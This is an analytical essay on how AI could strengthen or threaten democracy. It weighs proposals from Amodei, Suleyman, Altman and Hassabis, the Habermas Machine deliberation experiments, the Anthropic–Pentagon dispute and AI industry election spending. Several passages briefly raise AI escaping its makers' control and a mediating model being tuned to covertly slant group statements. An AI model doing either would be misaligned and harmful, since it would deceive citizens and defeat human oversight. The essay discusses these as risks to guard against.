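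His 2026 essay also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. This would let a defendant challenge an AI-assisted prosecution on more equal terms, although she would still lack the government's money and access to evidence.

Amodei also suggests using AI to monitor courts and police for violations of fundamental rights, which he says would make constitutions "more self-enforcing". For instance, an AI could compare every arrest report with the officer's camera footage and flag discrepancies, while human inspectors can check only a small sample. If serious violations are rare, most of the alerts will be false, a problem dictators face too. False alerts do less harm when they lead to a review instead of an arrest. The harder problem is that someone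 with the power to discipline the officer has to act on the alert, and police forces that ignore complaints today could ignore alerts too.

### Public services

Amodei would also like everyone to have an AI that gets them everything the government legally owes them. It would explain benefits, taxes and building rules in words they understand, and help them comply. He thinks poor services are a major cause of cynicism about government, since most people know the state mainly through places like the tax office.

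This is probably the most practical of his four domestic hopes. A citizen can use such an assistant without waiting for the agency to change anything, and she soon finds out whether her claim succeeded. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues expect that AI will be able to give citizens accurate information about their rights, but warn that models can be untruthful or overconfident and tend to echo the user's views. An assistant that wrongly told a woman she qualified for a benefit could leave her with a debt to repay.

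Changing the agencies themselves would be harder. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, Cowen asked the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark to imagine that AI could replace half the staff of a government department. Cowen wondered whether the department would first have to hire more people to manage the change, who they would be and what it would have to pay. He didn't see how it would ever work. Clark thought government might move slightly faster than Cowen expected, but neither had evidence to settle it.

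### Finding common ground

Amodei's remaining hope is that AI could gather citizens' opinions and help them find compromises. Researchers have tested this one directly. The best-known test comes from Google DeepMind, which Hassabis led at the time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tried it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question the procedure took about 15 minutes:

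1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. Members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members voted again.

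To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a generous bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Members modestly favoured the AI, preferring its statement to the amateur mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but rated both sets as equally fair summaries of the group's opinions. The AI's larger advantage was speed, as it wrote statements in seconds and people took several minutes.

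The discussions also moved people toward agreement, which the researchers measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. The gap grew by about eight points, but it did not grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found a similar change in the rounds that human mediators won, so mediation in general may explain the increase. The researchers surveyed people straight after the session, and this change could fade, as most of the change in the persuasion experiments did within months.

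Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their weight in the statements was also 29 percent at first, and rose to 36 percent after the round of criticism. Even so, members' own views tended to move towards the majority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements caused the shifts, which is reassuring about this system. But a city that wanted a bus line could tune the drafting model to favour it, and residents would see only a statement that seemed to come from their neighbours.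 Publishing the original opinions beside the statement would let people check for such a slant.

A city would also need to hear from far more than five people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the political scientist James Fishkin's point that it is hard to include many people, treat them equally and have them think carefully, all at once. A modern model can read a thousand opinions together, but it might produce a statement that is bland or based on opinions nobody expressed, and no person could easily check it. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all 100. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

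They have not yet tested this, and it could fail in a way that would not show up in small groups. Suppose one person at each table objects to the bus line because of the noise. If every table's statement leaves that objection out, the final statement will omit an objection shared by 100 residents. The round of criticism might restore it, since minority views gained weight in that round.

Participation is another obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the assembly no longer represents the public. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back, however fast the mediator is. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but citizens would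 not hear one another's reasons or reconsider their own views, which is much of the purpose of self-government.

Some critics think the approach has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. The Habermas Machine's makers reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement. But they designed the system to win approval, and a council deciding on a bus line needs to know exactly what its residents disagree about. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine does little to support these relationships because its users never talk to one another, though this may make them more candid.

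Amodei also hopes for better-informed citizens, but the Habermas Machine doesn't yet help inform them. It doesn't check facts, and the virtual assembly had no expert witnesses. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose adding an AI expert that would talk with each participant before the group meets, correct misinformation and help them put their views into words. An AI that can correct a thousand residents' mistakes about the bus line could also persuade them to vote for it, and Tessler and colleagues warn that such one-to-one coaching carries added risks of manipulation.

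## Who should hold power over AI

An AI that mediates between residents or advises them on a ballot measure can help them govern themselves only while whoever controls it allows it to. All four leaders have said that power over AI should not become too concentrated. They disagree about whose control would be most dangerous, and none proposes a remedy that would require his own company to leave the AI business.

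### Suleyman's dilemma

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens give the nation-state a monopoly on force. In return, they expect it to keep order, provide public services and use new technology while limiting the harm. He thinks AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms) threaten this bargain because they will be cheap, widely available and useful for almost anything, including attacks that once required an army or a state laboratory.

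Part of the strain comes from synthetic media (text, images, audio and video made by AI). The book's prologue opens with an example, a passage written by an AI. A state fails to protect its citizens when it can't stop a cyberattack, and convincing fakes can also make people doubt genuine announcements, such as an order to evacuate. The 2024 elections survived fakes of that year's quality, which counts against the more alarming versions of this forecast.

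Suleyman argues that if governments leave the technology open, someone may use it to cause a catastrophe. But if they try to prevent this by watching every laboratory, computer and conversation, they create a dystopia. He doesn't think giving up the technology would solve the problem, because going without it could also lead to disaster. He calls this "the dilemma" and hopes for a "narrow path" between openness and closure.

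The path depends on containment, his term for the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He titled his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and his thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The next chapter lists ten steps towards it, including a huge programme of technical safety research, independent audits, licences for the most capable systems, international treaties and a popular movement to demand all this. He also wants governments to buy time by using choke points, such as the few companies that make advanced chips.

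The list's main weakness is that it mostly doesn't explain why anyone would comply. Suleyman spends an earlier chapter on "unstoppable incentives" to build the technology, but a treaty or an audit works only if somebody has a reason to submit to it. Chip controls are an exception, because a company that can't buy chips can't train the largest models. But they do little about small models that already run on laptops, and it is cheap, widespread AI that strains the bargain. Containment would also give someone the power to watch and switch off other people's technology. Citizens would need a way to control whoever held that power, and a state weakened in the way he describes might not offer one.

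In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays within limits and under human control. The next month he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its makers' control. This commitment is hard to enforce because Microsoft would presumably judge for itself when a system had become that dangerous. It is also much narrower than containment, because it does not bind Microsoft's competitors.

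### Amodei's ranking

Amodei is more specific about who might abuse AI. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei judged possible abusers by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. He ranked them "in order of severity":

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
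2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. They need AI to defend themselves, but could turn it on their own citizens.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres. Most can't develop leading models, but they could seize the data centres, which companies from democracies often build there.
4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

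Democracies rank so high because AI weakens an old safeguard against repression. Governments have needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out repression, and some of them refuse, but AI tools need very few people to operate. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

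The ranking partly suits Anthropic, since it puts the government of its Chinese competitors first and AI companies last. But Amodei also gave second place to the government that regulates Anthropic and buys from it, and he admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for him to list AI companies. His order seems right for violent repression but less convincing for persuasion, because a company that already talks to hundreds of millions of people every week can slant their opinions without a police force. Amodei himself warns that companies could "brainwash" their users. For that danger, they probably belong above a country that merely has data centres.

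### Red lines and legal protections

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as red lines. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies can use both legitimately.

Amodei thinks his red line against mass surveillance is necessary even though the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, already makes mass surveillance illegal in the United States. He argues that the law relies on practical limits that AI removes. It would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation on public streets. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless, because nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe them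 all and infer what most citizens think of the government.

To address these worries, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that Congress stop the government from buying personal data in bulk from private companies and using it for domestic surveillance. He also wanted courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch". The switch would partly replace a soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order. It would help only if the court or panel learned of the order in time and the person who gave it could not cut off access to the switch.

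Amodei also proposes giving defendants a right to AI as capable as the government's. That right might rest on due process or the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer. It wouldn't help someone under secret surveillance who doesn't know that she has anything to contest. And if the strongest models are too dangerous to release, as Amodei thinks some may be, the government might have to use a weaker model in the case or let the defendant's lawyer use the restricted one under supervision. Amodei doesn't say which he would prefer.

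None of Amodei's civil-liberties proposals deals with mass propaganda, his other red line, which may be harder to legislate against. A law can forbid an agency to buy location data, but a law against persuading citizens would have to distinguish propaganda from a public health chatbot that encourages vaccination. His June plan for testing new models covers only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI research that speeds up those risks. There is good reason to keep the list narrow, since a government that could block a model for its political effects would have a powerful tool of censorship. But this leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei describes the danger as brainwashing, yet in January he wrote only that there "may also be value" in companies promising not to use their products as propaganda in their own favour.

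He does think AI companies need more checks than ordinary companies. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example, and says others should go further. The trust may restrain Anthropic's executives, but the public doesn't choose its members.

### Altman's case for wide access

Altman wants to prevent concentrated power by spreading AI widely. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, as Sharma (2026) reports in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*. He thought centralising such a technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he added that people would need "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth.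 He argued that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong, but avoids the much worse outcome of permanent totalitarian control.

This argument works when mistakes stay small. If one city uses AI badly, others can learn from it. But a person who uses AI to make a pathogen can harm the whole world. Altman raised this danger in the same speech and proposed "resilience", meaning defences across society. Amodei is doubtful about such defences in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment. Wide access therefore also carries a risk of catastrophe, as in Suleyman's dilemma.

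In April, after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". He also said he was proud of having refused Elon Musk unilateral control over OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. Two weeks later, in *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that everyone should have access to AI and that key decisions about it should be made through democratic processes, not just "by AI labs".

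Having access to an AI model is very different from having control over it. A voter who asks ChatGPT about her city's bus line has access, but she has no say in how it treats political questions, when it changes or what it costs, and she can't stop OpenAI from withdrawing the model. She can switch to a competitor, which gives her some influence as a customer, but she then depends on another company's decisions. A hundred million users have no more control over the model than she does unless some institution lets them decide together.

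OpenAI could give users more control by releasing its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. People could then run and alter a model on their own machines, and no company could take it back. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) notes that OpenAI released two such models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed, while Anthropic had released none. Both companies have a commercial reason to withhold weights, as well as a safety reason, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Releasing weights would still give the public no say in what OpenAI builds next.

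Democratic decisions are the more important part of Altman's position, and the vaguer part. In *Our principles* he names no decision that OpenAI would hand over and no process that could overrule the company. In India he suggested that superintelligence would probably have to help people design the new governance mechanisms. If so, OpenAI or a competitor would have to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to govern it.

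Altman also sees a danger in too much caution. In the August 2026 interview that SiliconANGLE describes, he said that people who are very afraid of losing control of AI may want to trade away a lot of liberty for safety. He has a point, because any authority strong enough to halt dangerous AI could also decide who gets to build it. But in September he gave the two dangers equal weight. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that humanity could lose control of AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else. He called for a "narrow middle path", a phrase much like the one Suleyman used three years earlier.

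Altman made this statement days after Amodei published an essay calling on companies to pace AI development. In Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman accepts slower progress for the sake of safety and welcomes independent auditors and federal rules, but says companies shouldn't wait for legislation. This is sensible safety policy, but it means that for now the companies decide how fast to go, which is one of the key decisions he said they should not make alone.

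Altman's international position has a similar tension. In July he still presented AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. In his September statement, he opposed any single country having outsized power. Yet according to Axios, the United States would lead the international forum he proposed that summer, which was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

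### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis has said more about coordination than about democracy. By January 2026 he was arguing that a pause in AI development by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. He admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

In July he proposed an institution to set such standards. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokerage firms fund and the government oversees. AI companies would fund the new body, the United States would lead it, and technical experts would staff it. Companies would share new models with it 30 days before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Reviews would be voluntary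 at first, but passing them could later become a condition of selling in the market. He had discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and competing companies, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports.

A slowdown that covers every leading company is the strongest part of the plan. It addresses the "race to the bottom" Hassabis described at Stanford, because a company that paused would not lose ground to the others. The plan is weaker abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and notes that China had called for a global organisation open to all countries. Access to the American market would give some companies a reason to submit, but a Chinese company that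 sells mostly at home could do without it. A body that China stays out of can't deliver the worldwide minimum that Hassabis said a pause requires.

Voters would have a very indirect role. Americans elect the president and Congress, the government would oversee the body, and the body's experts would judge the models. People in other countries would have even less influence, although they would use many of the same models. Leaving decisions to experts is reasonable for technical questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and voters already leave aircraft safety to specialists. It is much less reasonable for questions about values, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical progress. A decision to slow the whole industry down involves both kinds of question.

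Funding is also a problem, because a body that depends on AI companies for its budget and much of its expertise may come to see risks as they do. After AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared standards framework in June, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. The same conditions would improve Hassabis's plan. Amodei's alternative, an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, could block models from its first day. It would answer more directly to elected officials, but they could abuse it, so Amodei wants protections against political favouritism.

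### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within weeks of Amodei's January essay, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over his red lines. The US military was using Claude under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 Amodei publicly refused to drop the two restrictions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court over the label.

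Anthropic said it accepted the military's right to make military decisions and had never objected to any particular operation. It considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, and it considered today's AI too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon said that it did not intend to conduct such surveillance or use such weapons, that mass surveillance was already illegal, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military acts within the law.

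The Pentagon had a serious democratic argument, since the president, unlike Amodei, was elected. But the two sides were arguing about what the law doesn't prohibit. If agencies can lawfully buy people's location records and have AI analyse them, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out the surveillance Amodei fears. Congress could settle this by changing the law. Until it does, a contract clause is weak protection, because the government can find another supplier.

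It found one within hours, when OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified work. Altman said the agreement also barred domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He later conceded that the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance. PC Gamer reports that one of OpenAI's hardware leaders resigned over the company's government work, citing among other things the potential for "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight". Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to Trump, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

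Anthropic kept its word even though doing so hurt the company, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything in Amodei's essays. But the same ability to refuse a government's request for surveillance would let a company refuse a request that voters support. The dispute illustrates Amodei's later warning that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

### Money in the 2026 elections

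AI companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the rules. The largest industry group, a political committee called Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours one national framework over separate state laws and opposed candidates who had promoted state regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards.

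OpenAI says that the company itself does not fund such committees and that Brockman gives his own money. This is a legal distinction, though voters may reasonably doubt that it matters much when the donor is the company's president. Anthropic presented its gift as support for sensible rules against much better-funded opponents. By April, Platformer noted, it was also saying that its donations could not be used to influence federal elections, which would still allow spending on state elections and issue advertising. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's own proposals on testing and job losses.

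Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, contrasts Altman's praise of democratic governance with OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill, lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Lobbying is a legitimate part of democracy, and a company can oppose a bad bill in good faith. Amodei had mixed feelings about the California bill. But Altman wrote that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies, and OpenAI has often worked to limit what that process can require of it.

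Anthropic's spending fits its leader's words better, since it supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that also bind Anthropic. But the company is still paying to shape the rules for its own industry. Advertising from either side counts as propaganda, and voters who don't follow AI policy may never learn which company's view of regulation an ad promotes.
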